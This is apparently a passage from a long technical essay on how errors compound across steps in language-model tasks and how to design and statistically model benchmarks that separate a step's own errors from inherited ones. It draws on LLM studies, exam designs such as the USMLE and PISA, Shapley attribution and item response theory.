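The law assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that earlier errors don't change the chance of later ones, and that the model never recovers from an error. The first assumption is easy to relax by giving each step its own conditional correctness, as in the multicomponent model. But a single average can mislead when some filings are harder than others, and more so in a long task than in the earlier two-step example. If accuracy per step is 99% on half the filings and 91% on the other half, the average is 95%, and the law predicts that 36% of 20-step reports will be free of errors. The true share is 48%.

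The second assumption matters less than it seems because the law gives the share of runs in which every step is right. An error may change the model's behaviour and lead to more errors, but that run was already imperfect, so the share of perfect runs doesn't fall.

Recovery can make a large difference to the final result. Suppose each step uses the previous result, and the model gets a step right 95% of the time when that result is right. After an error, it has a fixed chance at each later step of returning to the correct value. The table shows how often the latest result is right:

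| Steps | No recovery | 5% chance of recovery per step | 20% chance of recovery per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70% | 74% | 83% |
| 20 | 36% | 56% | 80% |
| 50 | 8% | 50% | 80% |

If a model has a 5% chance of going wrong at each step and, once wrong, a 20% chance of recovering at each step, its accuracy settles at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05) = 80%, however long the task gets. The report could still contain wrong figures from before a recovery.

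A model can also complete a long chain without recovering from errors if each step is reliable enough. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a language model work through MD5, a procedure that turns a file into a short code, in 196 dependent tool calls. One wrong digit in MD5 almost always ruins the result, so even a 50% chance of success requires an accuracy of about 99.65% per call. Repeating basic operations and comparing the answers made the arithmetic reliable by catching errors before they were carried forward. *LEAD* (2026) argues that larger models improve single steps but errors still compound, and that long tasks have to be split up to remain stable.

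### Testing the product rule on four-step questions

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents 967 questions that each take four steps to answer. One asks which political party in the country of *Candida*'s author was founded *n* years before 1968, where *n* is the number of ways to choose a committee of three from seven candidates. A model has to identify the author as Bernard Shaw and his country as Ireland, calculate that there are 35 possible committees, and pick Fine Gael, the party founded in 1933.

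The study tested each step twice, once with the correct answers to the earlier steps and once with the model's own answers. When models answered without writing out their reasoning, they got the last step wrong in 33.0% of cases with their own earlier answers, only 4.7 points more than with the correct ones. Most of the last step's errors therefore come from its own difficulty rather than from earlier mistakes.

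The published step scores also allow a test of the product rule. With written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 93.6%, 95.9%, 93.4% and 80.1% of the four steps right. These multiply to 67.1%, but it answered 73.1% of the whole questions correctly. The table compares the product with the observed accuracy for three models:

| Model | Written reasoning? | Product of the steps | Product plus guessing | Observed |
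|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 67.1% | 71.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 66.2% | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | yes | 65.4% | 69.5% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 47.9% | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 41.7% | 50.9% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | no | 44.5% | 52.7% | 44.9% |

Step scores are available for 15 models. All 15 did better on the whole questions than the product of their step scores predicts when they used written reasoning, and 12 did when they did not.

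Guessing explains much of the difference. The whole question has four answer options, so a model that makes a mistake in one of the first three steps still has a 25% chance of picking the right one. The "plus guessing" column adds these lucky answers, but not those at the last step, which that step's score already includes. Adding them leaves a gap of 1.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with written reasoning, which could be chance, since the standard error with 967 questions is about 1.4 points.

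Models can also do better than blind guessing, because the whole question has the same answer options as its last step. In the *Candida* question, all four options are Irish parties, so a model doesn't have to identify the play's author to answer.

A third explanation is positive dependence. If some questions are about obscure subjects, a model's errors will cluster in those questions, and the product will be too low, as it was for the simple and complicated filings.

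Gu and colleagues say that each step's question in this table includes the answers from preceding steps, but they don't say whether these are the correct answers or the model's own. If they are the model's own, the step scores already include errors carried over from earlier steps, and multiplying the scores counts some errors twice.

The product rule can also fail in the opposite direction. When the models had passed all four steps of a question separately, they answered the whole question correctly only about 60% of the time without writing out their reasoning. If passing the separate steps were enough, their accuracy would have been close to 100%. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by 21.9 points, so much of the difficulty lay in combining the steps.

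The two deviations partly cancel out. If the 60% also applies to Claude Sonnet 4.6, its overall accuracy of 55.4% means that it correctly answered about half of the questions on which it failed at least one step. A product that matches the observed accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model worked through the steps as a chain.

### How a model's past errors change its behaviour

A tester has to remove the effect of the carried value to isolate changed behaviour. Sinha and colleagues did this with a running sum. They gave models a list of 100 common words, each with a number between −99 and 99, then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number, add it to the total and report the new total. The instructions contained the whole plan, so a model couldn't fail through bad planning.

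Their accuracy measure is a follow-through score, which counts a step as correct if it follows from the model's previous answer, even if that answer was wrong. For example, if the true total is 57 and the next number is −64, the correct new total is −7. A model that wrongly reported 47 instead of 57 still passes if it now reports −17.

Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs. Its average conditional correctness over those turns (the chance of getting a turn right after no earlier mistakes) was therefore at most about 95.5%. Past errors can't explain a run's first mistake. Accuracy may drop after the first turn partly because that turn is easier, since the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number.

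Accuracy continued to fall in later turns, which could be due to the length of the conversation or the errors in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models did worse than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they too made more mistakes as the share of errors rose.

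Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. Larger models are better at this, which may be why making models larger didn't fix the problem.

Reasoning before each answer did. Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode switched on were about as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. The other remedies were less successful:

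| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Asking an ordinary model to write out its steps | Accuracy still fell as errors in the history increased |
| Asking the model to recheck its previous total | Mixed results, with mistakes in the checks themselves |
| Showing the model only its most recent turns | Accuracy improved, but the method suits only tasks that don't need older information |

It is not clear what the thinking models did differently. According to Sinha and colleagues, their reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. But a model that ignores its previous total has to add up all the numbers again, which gives the true total. If the previous total was wrong, that answer would count as a failure under the follow-through definition, yet the thinking models' scores stayed high. If the scores at turn 100 compared answers with the true total, the result shows that these models didn't use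 the previous total, which is a form of recovery. If the scores followed the definition, it shows that past errors didn't disturb the models' next step. The paper's description doesn't make clear which scoring method was used.

Models also repeat their mistakes outside this artificial task. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three tests of AI agents and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept repeating an unsuccessful search. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured a similar effect in very small models. In one with 360 million parameters, the probability of choosing a particular tool call from a set of candidates rose from 9% to 86% after the model had seen that call fail.

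Newer models still lose accuracy on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional worlds in which one event has to cause the next. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score with only a few. It lost much less when it worked inside Codex CLI, a program that lets a model run and edit code. Unlike in the running-sum experiment, nobody planted errors in the history, so the fall could have any of the causes above.

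### Separating lookup, processing and counting

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored three parts of each step separately. Qwen3-8B, without thinking mode, received 400 records one at a time. It had to number each record, copy its code in capitals and add two numbers, or flag the record as a duplicate if the code had appeared before. These are the results of 20 runs:

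| Part of the step | Errors |
|---|---|
| Recognizing duplicates | 0.19% per step before step 200, 1.1% after |
| Processing the current record | 0.37% to 0.49% per step throughout |
| Counting the records | None in 8,000 steps |

Each percentage is the chance of a first error of that type, so subtracting it from 100% gives the conditional correctness. A single overall accuracy would not have shown that only one of the three parts clearly got worse.

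That part had also become harder, because codes could repeat after 150 or 300 steps only late in a run. For repeats after 5 or 40 steps, which occurred throughout, the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it, so it didn't get worse at the same task. But it wrongly flagged more new codes as duplicates, one in the first half of the runs and 39 in the second half, when there were many more old codes to confuse them with.

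In a follow-up, Serval planted an error in the counter by adding 10 to one of the model's own answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting correctly from the wrong number and never corrected it. The error changed the number the model carried forward but not how it counted, so its counting was still perfect under follow-through scoring, though every later count was wrong under strict scoring. When each later message included the correct previous count, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

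Irrelevant text before every record affected the counter much more than the processing of records. The chance of a first counting error was only 0.7% per step, but the counter went wrong in all 20 runs and seldom recovered, so 63% of all counts were wrong. In shorter runs with the same disturbance, repeating the correct count before every record prevented all counting errors. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of 15 runs that received one, five never returned to the right count, and four returned to it for at least five steps and then went wrong again.

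These results cover one artificial task and one small model. The model carried the wrong number forward partly because the instructions told it to continue its count. The running sum gave a different result because each turn required a lookup and an addition, while the counter only required adding 1.

The study's first scoring method gave each answer only one error label, as *FinAuditing* does. This could have made it seem that irrelevant text affected only the counter, so Serval rescored every part of every answer separately.

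### Carried errors in long data analyses

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these tests to report writing. It contains 68 data analyses with 2,225 requests in all, built from public notebooks on the data science website Kaggle. The model writes and runs code, and its variables stay in memory from one request to the next. The earliest request that a new one depends on is, on average, 11.3 turns back.

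The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48.5% of the requests correctly. On average across the models, accuracy fell by nearly 47 points between the first and last tenth of an analysis. Part of this fall comes from changes in the requests themselves:

| Kind of request | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Define active users as those with at least 10 sessions | 44.4% |
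| Update | From now on, require 20 sessions | 32.2% |
| Counterfactual | Recalculate this one result as if the limit were 5 | 28.5% |
| Rollback | Go back to the first definition | 22.2% |

A rollback can't come first, because there has to be something to go back to. But the easiest and hardest kinds of request differ by only 22 points. Even if all early requests were initial ones and all late requests were rollbacks, the change in kind would account for less than half of the fall. The true share is probably smaller, since models do badly on rollbacks partly because they may already have made errors by then.

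Late requests can also depend on more earlier results, and accuracy fell as the number of these dependencies rose. The drop may reflect inherited errors as well as greater difficulty, because a request that uses three earlier results has three chances to inherit an error. The data can't separate these explanations because the models never received the correct earlier results. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) argues that long tasks in general are harder partly because they require more work. It therefore treats a declining curve as evidence of how a system will perform in use, not why it fails.

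Xu and colleagues also classified the failures. They had the coding agent Codex label 3,207 wrong answers, and people who labelled a sample without seeing its choices agreed with it 81.5% of the time. Between 52% and 69% of each model's failures were of a kind specific to long tasks:

| Long-task failure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Cascade error | The current work is right, but it uses a wrong earlier result |
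| State management error | The model uses or restores the wrong version of the analysis |
| Context memory error | The model forgets or overlooks earlier information |

Cascade errors were the largest of the three groups, so they made up at least a third of the long-task failures, or at least 17% of all failures. They would fail under strict scoring but pass under follow-through scoring, which makes them carried values. Carried errors probably affected more answers than this, because each answer received only one main label, and an answer with a carried error could have been labeled for a coding mistake instead.

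The models also took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request (such as running a piece of code) late in an analysis than at the start. Xu and colleagues suggest that this gave the models fewer chances to find earlier mistakes. Later requests may also have needed fewer steps because the data were already loaded.

### When models recover from errors

Reasoning models can recover well from errors planted in their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weights models on problems that all of them had already solved. They interrupted each model's written reasoning, inserted a wrong step, a false fact or some other disturbance, and let the model continue eight times. For nearly all problems, more than half of the continuations still reached the right answer. The smallest model recovered least often,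 and early disturbances did more damage than late ones.

In one problem, the planted false fact was that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The model's output questioned this, returned to the wording of the problem and set up the correct equation. Expressions of doubt like this became more common after a disturbance. When another model rewrote the reasoning in a more assertive style without changing its content, doubt became less common and accuracy fell. Doubt therefore seems to help with recovery, though the rewriting may also have changed other aspects of the reasoning.

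Recovery also takes time and money. A planted false fact made the rest of the reasoning 11% to 21% longer in seven of the nine models, and much longer in the other two. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that models recovered less fully when the first step was wrong. Most lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points of accuracy, although one large model, Qwen3-235B, was unaffected.

Models recover from their own errors much less often. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) calculated how often models reached the right answer after at least one detected failure in their reasoning. Reasoning models did so 23% of the time on a set of visual puzzles and about 46% of the time on mathematics problems with images. When there was no detected failure, accuracy was 96% to 99%.

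This difference probably comes from the choice of problems. Von Recum and colleagues planted errors in problems that the models could solve, while a model's own errors occur mostly in problems that are difficult for it. The lack of knowledge that caused such an error can also prevent the model from correcting it. The recovery rate from planted errors therefore probably overstates how often a model recovers from its own misreadings.

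Training on planted errors has the same weakness. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognize and correct such errors, but this didn't significantly improve performance even on simple tasks. The models often recognized one of their own mistakes and then repeated it.

When a model reaches the right answer after a wrong step, it may have ignored the step rather than recovered from it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a test for this, which removes the question so that the model has to answer from the faulty reasoning alone. If the model gets the right answer only when it has the question, it might have solved the problem from scratch instead of correcting the error.

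Xu and colleagues tried to help GPT-5.4 recover from errors by deleting its variables once during each data analysis. The model could still read the conversation but had to rebuild what it needed. Accuracy after the deletion rose slightly in analyses that had gone badly without deletion and fell substantially in those that had gone well without it. Xu and colleagues see this as a trade-off, since deletion removes both wrong and useful results.

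Chance could produce the same pattern. Some of the analyses that went badly were unlucky, and even without a deletion, a second run would usually go better for those and worse for the ones that were lucky. A fair test would sort the analyses by one set of ordinary runs, then compare the runs with the deletion to a second set of ordinary runs.

In a report, recovery from an error also depends on whether anything in the filing reveals it. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to check a false statement. In a filing, a model that misreads revenue as 420 million can detect the error because the figure conflicts with the stated growth. But if it reads the profit of 52 million as 53 million, the margin becomes a plausible 10.2%, and nothing prompts the model to recheck the profit unless another figure contradicts it.

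## Test designs that separate a step's own errors from inherited ones

A tester has to control each step's input to find out what a language model would have done without an earlier mistake. Examiners face the same problem, because a candidate who fails part (a) of a question should still get a fair attempt at part (b).

### How examinations break the chain

The simplest method is to give everyone the correct result before the next question. "Show that" questions in mathematics exams do this by printing the result, so a candidate who can't derive it can still use it in the next part.

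A later question can give away the answer to an earlier one, and locking the earlier answer stops candidates from using the hint. The USMLE's *Multiple-Choice Questions*, a guide to the exams that license doctors in the United States, describes two kinds of question sets about a single patient. In an ordinary set, the questions are independent, and candidates can answer them in any order. In a sequential set, they must click a button to see the next question, and then can't change their previous answer.

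In the guide's example of a sequential set, a two-year-old girl has a seizure during a fever, and candidates have to choose an additional drug. The right answer is none. The next question starts two weeks later, when she is well and has had no further symptoms. Every candidate gets this continuation, including those who prescribed an epilepsy drug. Without the lock, some might take her recovery as a hint and change their first answer.

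Locking also stops candidates from correcting their own mistakes. *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination* found that 68.9% of candidates changed at least one answer when they could go back. Of these, 45.6% raised their score and 26.8% lowered it. The average effect was small, since 0.60 answers per candidate went from wrong to right and 0.40 from right to wrong.

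The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) used a more elaborate method in the 2015 collaborative problem-solving test of PISA, its international survey of 15-year-olds' skills. About 125,000 students solved problems by chatting with computer programs that acted as teammates. The OECD's *How does PISA measure students' ability to collaborate?* (2017) explains that these programs returned the problem to the same state whatever the student did, so that everyone faced the same decisions. Students also had to choose a reply at every decision point, so nobody could skip an item.

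One purpose of this reset was to protect local independence, which the OECD's *PISA 2015 Technical Report* (2017) calls a central assumption of most IRT models. The OECD's *PISA 2015 Assessment and Analytical Framework* describes a programmed "rescue" that starts the next task when a student fails to finish the current one, and says that this makes the items independent.

*Collaborative problem-solving design in large-scale assessments* (He, 2023) describes a task in which a team has to help a visitor get to the airport. A student who immediately tells the others where they are earns 2 points and moves on to the next stage. After one of the wrong replies, a teammate asks whether the student is at school, which gives the student a second chance, worth 1 point and scored as a separate item.

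Only students who failed the first item saw the second, the rescue item. Everyone else scored 0 on it, which could create a strong negative correlation between the two scores. Rescue items caused dependence in two of the test's six units. The analysts merged each such pair into one item, worth 2 points for answering the first item correctly, 1 point for succeeding after the rescue and 0 otherwise. They also merged other items whose residuals were still correlated.

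A tester of language models can avoid this problem by supplying the correct figures in every run, not only after a misreading. The tester should also record the model's own figures before supplying the correct ones. Otherwise the extraction score could include figures the model copied from the tester.

### Scoring a test with built-in help

Merging items loses some information about the separate answers. Nash (2012), in *Technology Enabled Assessments*, compared this approach with several others on data from Assistments, an online mathematics program for middle schools. A student who answers a problem correctly goes on to the next one, while a student who gets it wrong receives a series of smaller questions about the skills involved. For a problem on congruent triangles, the smaller questions cover congruence, perimeter and solving an equation, and the student then tries the original problem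 again. Students can also ask for hints, the last of which always gives the correct answer so that they can continue.

Nash tested seven scoring models on 32 of these problems. The baseline used only the answers to the main problems. The other six used the smaller questions as well, in three different ways, each with and without additional variables:

| Treatment of the smaller questions | Nash's verdict |
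|---|---|
| Separate right-or-wrong items, ignoring dependence | Best overall |
| One score with several levels for each problem | A good alternative if ignoring dependence is unacceptable |
| A testlet for each problem | Not practical or useful |

All three conclusions apply to this program, but Nash found that models which used the help were better overall than the baseline. The first-place result is a less convincing reason to ignore dependence, because one criterion was how much information about ability each model provided, and a model that counts linked answers as separate evidence overstates that information. Nash also compared the ability estimates with state test scores, which is a fairer check because overstating precision doesn't improve a model's result.

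In Nash's data, only some students saw the smaller questions. A language model can attempt every step of every filing, with or without help, so the tester can design the test to remove much of the dependence.

### Four conditions for the same report

For the margin task, the tester can separate the effects of extraction and calculation with four conditions. *Omanic* compared a model's own earlier answers with correct ones for single steps, and this design does so for two steps at once. The last column shows invented results:

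| Condition | Figures | Margins | Second-year margin in the faulty run | Correct conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own inputs | Model's own | Model calculates | 12.4% | 50% |
| Correct extraction supplied | Correct | Model calculates | 10.0% if it divides correctly | 68% |
| Correct calculation supplied | Model's own | Program calculates | 12.4% | 52% |
| Both supplied | Correct | Program calculates | 10.0% | 75% |

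In the third condition, a program does the arithmetic with the model's own figures, as in follow-through marking. It therefore supplies a margin of 12.4% in the faulty run, although the firm's true margin is 10.0%. If the tester supplied 10.0% instead, the misread revenue would no longer affect the conclusion, so the condition would correct for errors in extraction as well as calculation.

Supplying the correct figures raises accuracy by 18 points if the model does its own arithmetic (from 50% to 68%), but by 23 points if a program does it (from 52% to 75%). The difference arises because some runs need both repairs. In the simplest case, out of every 100 runs, 18 need only the right figures, 2 need only the right arithmetic and 5 need both. Whichever repair comes second gets the credit for those 5. Averaging the two orders divides them equally:

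| Order of repair | Extraction | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction first | 68 − 50 = 18 | 75 − 68 = 7 |
| Calculation first | 75 − 52 = 23 | 52 − 50 = 2 |
| Average | 20.5 | 4.5 |

This average is called the Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it as a way to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it. Here it suggests the bank should improve extraction before calculation.

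The remaining 25 points, from 75% to 100%, come from reasoning errors, because the model had the correct figures and margins but still reached the wrong conclusion. They also include any mistakes in the answer key or the marking.

However, reasoning is always repaired last in this calculation, which makes its share larger. Suppose a program drew the conclusion from the model's own margins and accuracy rose from 50% to 63%. Repairing reasoning first would then add only 13 points, because many of the margins would still be wrong. To treat all three steps equally, the tester would need to test all eight combinations of repaired and unrepaired steps and average each step's gain over the six possible orders of repair. This is possible for the loan condition, but not for conclusions that no program can draw.

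Estimating small shares also takes a lot of data. With 500 different filings in each condition, calculation's 4.5-point share has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. The 5-point difference between the two orders has a standard error of about 4.3 points and could easily be due to chance. Using the same filings in all four conditions usually reduces these standard errors, because a hard filing then lowers all four results.

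### Planting a wrong figure

None of the four conditions shows whether a model that gets the wrong conclusion from a wrong figure had noticed the mistake. To test this, the tester can add a condition with a planted error. Unlike the experiment that planted errors throughout a model's history, this one needs only a single wrong input. The tester supplies a second-year revenue of 420 million, while the filing still gives 520 million and says that revenue grew by 8%. The model's response can then take several forms:

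| Margin | Conclusion | Comment on the revenue | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.4% | No breach | None | Faithful use of the wrong figure |
| 12.4% | No breach | Warns that 420 contradicts the filing | Noticed but not corrected |
| 10.0% | Breach | Replaces 420 with 520 | Noticed and corrected |
| 10.0% | Breach | None | Either a silent correction or no use of the supplied figure |
| Any other | Either | None | A new error |

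The planted figure should lead to a different conclusion from the true one. A revenue of 620 million would be a poor choice, because the model would correctly report a breach whether it used that figure or replaced it with the true one.

Whether faithful use is a failure depends on the instructions. If they say that an auditor has checked the figures and the model must use them, a margin of 12.4% is what the bank asked for, though a warning would still be useful. If they tell the model to check the figures against the filing, the same answer shows that it didn't. The tester has to decide which response counts as correct before running the test.

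The tester also needs to supply the correct figure in the same way and count false alarms. A model that questions 60% of wrong figures is fairly good at noticing errors if it questions only 5% of correct ones, but if it questions 60% of those too, it can't tell wrong figures from correct ones. In a version without the filing, the model has nothing to compare the figure with, so a margin of 12.4% shows only that the model can divide.

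PISA included a similar test of whether students notice that something has gone wrong. In one problem, each member of a team agrees to answer questions on one subject, and the student takes geography. Before the student can start, someone else answers the first geography question. To get the mark, the student has to remind the team of the agreement.

The OECD rated this item's difficulty at 992, on a scale where the average score was 500 and about two thirds of students scored between 400 and 600. The previous item, which only required students to click on their own subject, was rated 357. The difficulty of noticing the problem may not explain the whole gap. The correct reply didn't sound very cooperative, so a student could have noticed the problem and still chosen a friendlier answer. For the same reason, people who test language models should score noticing an error separately from correcting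 it.

Models tend to recover more easily from planted errors than from their own. A tester can reduce this difference by planting a wrong figure that the same model produced in an earlier run on the same filing.

### What replacing a component proves

Engineers often replace part of a working system and count the errors that remain. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering*, published in May 2026, did this with 1,147 questions about company reports. The full system had a search component trained on financial documents, wrote executable code for calculations and checked its own answers. The paper compares its errors with those of a basic system:

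| Main error | Basic system | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 208 | 25 |
| Data extraction | 120 | 79 |
| Formula or logic | 85 | 51 |
| Combining several tables | 76 | 77 |
| Terminology | 47 | 34 |
| Total | 536 | 266 |

The paper credits the code with the 88% fall in arithmetic errors. Code probably prevented many of them, but this comparison can't show how many because several components changed at once. Removing only the code from the full system lowered accuracy from 76.81% to 73.14%, a loss of about 42 correct answers. That is far fewer than the 183 arithmetic errors that had disappeared. One likely reason is that the system also repeats the arithmetic when it checks an answer, which catches some of the same errors.

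Better arithmetic won't fix an answer calculated from a wrong input. One question asked what percentage of revenue came from the Asia-Pacific region. The system found the region's revenue of $1,283 million but used $4,892 million as the total instead of $4,731 million. It didn't detect the mistake, because both totals were plausible. Dividing by the wrong total gives 26.2%, but the correct answer is 27.1%.

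The number of multi-table errors hardly changed, but they may not have been the same errors, because each wrong answer received only one label. An answer with both an arithmetic error and a wrong total from another table might have been labeled an arithmetic error at first, then a multi-table error once the code had fixed the arithmetic. The full system could therefore have solved some of the original 76 questions while other multi-table errors became visible.

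The paper provides better evidence in a separate experiment, which combined four search methods with four ways of reasoning. Four of the 16 combinations form the same design as the four conditions for the margin task:

| Search component | Written reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|
| General | 64.53% | 70.14% |
| Trained on financial documents | 68.74% | 74.51% |

Code added 5.61 points with the general search component and 5.77 with the financial one, so the order of repair hardly matters. On average, code accounted for 5.7 points of the improvement and better search for 4.3.

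If nothing else changed, this shows that code improved the system, but some of the errors it prevented may not have been arithmetic errors. In one example, the system had to find the annual growth rate of operating expenses that rose from $2,847 million to $3,214 million over two years. The correct compound rate is about 6.25%. Without code, the model divided the total growth by two and got 6.45%. The paper calls this an arithmetic error, but the model had used the wrong formula. Asking for code may have led it to choose the right one.

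Replacing a step also shows only how much the change helps one system, given that system's other parts. Code might add much less to a system that already checks its arithmetic or rarely finds the right figures. The 18-point gain from correct extraction in the margin task came from perfect figures supplied by the tester, and a real database with mistakes or missing entries would probably add less.

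### Controlling the side effects

Supplying correct answers may also give the model a hint about later steps. From a list that contains only revenue and operating profit, it can infer which figures matter and get an idea of how to combine them. Some of the 18 points could come from this hint. To check, the tester can give the model its own figures, mistakes included, in the same layout. If accuracy rises from 50% to 54%, 4 of the 18 points come from the presentation and 14 from correcting the figures. The tester can also add costs, net profit and other figures to the list, so that the model still has to choose which ones to use.

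Giving a step correct inputs also removes the model's chance to recover from an earlier error. In the financial system, allowing three rounds of searching and checking instead of one raised accuracy from 71.47% to 76.81%. A test that always supplied the right passages would miss much of this gain. The tester should run the whole task in two further ways, once with earlier answers locked and once with the model free to reopen the filing and change them. If accuracy is 44% with the lock and 50% without it, being able to revise adds 6 points. The condition with the planted error can help show whether the model uses that freedom to correct mistakes.

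In normal use, a model might never receive a neat list of verified figures, and it might rely on such a list more than on its own notes. The tester can make the test more realistic by supplying the figures in the form the planned system would use, such as a database record. The tester can also copy the wording from a run in which the same model extracted the figures correctly, but this works only for filings where the model sometimes succeeds.

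PISA's designers also had to check whether their controlled setting resembled real life. The OECD commissioned a study in which some students worked first with a computer agent and later in person with a human partner. Their results with the agent predicted their results with the human moderately well. A bank could similarly connect the database and check whether accuracy rises to about 68%, the figure predicted from the test.

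Testers still need to report end-to-end accuracy, because a bank that gives the model ordinary scans will get the right conclusion 50% of the time, not 75%. Supplying correct inputs can also change which of two models scores higher. Suppose a second model reaches the right conclusion in 60% of runs on its own and in 70% when the tester supplies both correct figures and correct calculations. The first model does better with that help, but the second is the better choice for a bank that has only the scans.

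## Fitting test models to language models

In the last example, one language model did better when the tester supplied figures and calculations, and the other did better with the scans alone. A single ability can't describe a language model in both setups, so the tester has to decide what counts as a respondent before fitting a statistical model.

### What counts as a respondent

There are three choices:

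| Respondent | Meaning of ability | Meaning of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A language model | Average performance over several prompts and sets of tools | How hard a step is for language models in general |
| A system (a language model with one prompt and one set of tools) | Performance in that setup | How hard the step is for systems of this kind |
| A run | How well one attempt went | How often attempts by the same system fail at the step |

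A tester might give some language models a calculator. If the respondent is the system, the calculator raises the ability of the systems that have it, and the division stays as difficult as before. If the respondent is the language model, the calculator is part of the test conditions and makes the division easier. If the respondent is the run, ability can change from one attempt to the next, and a run that misreads the revenue gets a low ability even though the system is the same. Yazdani and colleagues treated each run as a respondent to compare answers to one prompt. A bank, however, chooses a system, which is one language model with one prompt and one set of tools, so the system is the right respondent for its purposes.

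*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) also measured systems, pairing each of 14 language models with three prompt configurations to get 42. The prompt belongs in the definition of a system because repeated runs don't average out its effect. A thousand runs with one badly worded prompt give a precise estimate of performance with that prompt. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that wording, settings and context shift a language model's performance systematically, whereas test theory treats such deviations as random error. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), testers can average out variation between items, prompt wordings and repeats by using more of each, but should report the effects of the scoring method and the temperature (the setting for randomness) separately.

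A tester can also split a system's ability into parts. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, did this for coding agents, which combine a language model with a scaffold, meaning the tools and instructions around it:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)))

They tested the formula on new combinations of language model and scaffold, though the data used to fit it included each model and each scaffold separately. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, the formula's AUC was 0.930. Using only each task's average success rate gave 0.852, and a model fitted to all the data, including the outcomes to be predicted, gave 0.949.

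For step scores, this sum needs a separate scaffold effect for each step. Suppose a language model passes both reading and division 73% of the time, and a calculator adds 2 units to its single ability value. The formula then predicts 95% for both steps, even though a calculator doesn't help with reading a blurred scan. Ge and colleagues also warn that the two parts of the sum may stop being independent as developers train language models for particular scaffolds.

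### Few language models, many of them related

Test developers usually calibrate a test (estimate the properties of its items) using answers from hundreds or thousands of people. A report benchmark may have only ten language models as respondents, because every report takes time and money to produce and grade.

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, a framework from November 2026, reports simulations in which the error in an item's estimated difficulty and discrimination fell with the square root of the number of language models, so halving the error took four times as many models. Asking the same language model again reduces the noise in its result but doesn't add a respondent.

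The framework gets more information from each respondent by using the probability that a language model assigns to the correct option of a multiple-choice question. Two language models that assign the correct option probabilities of 55% and 99% would both score 1 in ordinary marking, but the probabilities distinguish them. In the simulations, adding 50 language models with probabilities to 100 with right-or-wrong scores improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong scores. But adding respondents with right-or-wrong scores to 100 with probabilities at first made the estimates worse, because the method gives the noisier scores the same weight as the probabilities.

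These gains depend on the two kinds of score having the same average, which was true by design in the simulations. In real data on 22 language models with both kinds of score, the right-or-wrong scores tended to give higher ability estimates. A report also has no answer options to attach probabilities to, but the tester can get a similar number by repeating runs. For example, a system that reads the revenue correctly in 17 of 20 runs scores 0.85 on that step instead of 0 or 1.

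Standard software can fail even with results from many language models. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026), the common IRT program mirt failed to reach a solution on four of six benchmarks, despite having results from 2,211 language models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation methods under 18,000 simulated conditions. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few language models or their abilities didn't follow a normal distribution. Both are true of a typical group of ten language models, with a few leading systems and some small, cheap ones.

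Discrimination is especially hard to estimate. If every language model above some ability passes an item and every one below it fails, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step and the estimated discrimination is infinite. With few respondents, this often happens by chance. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) split a group of up to 192 language models into halves and fitted each half separately. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other half on one benchmark and 38% on another. Priors, which pull extreme estimates towards typical values, raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

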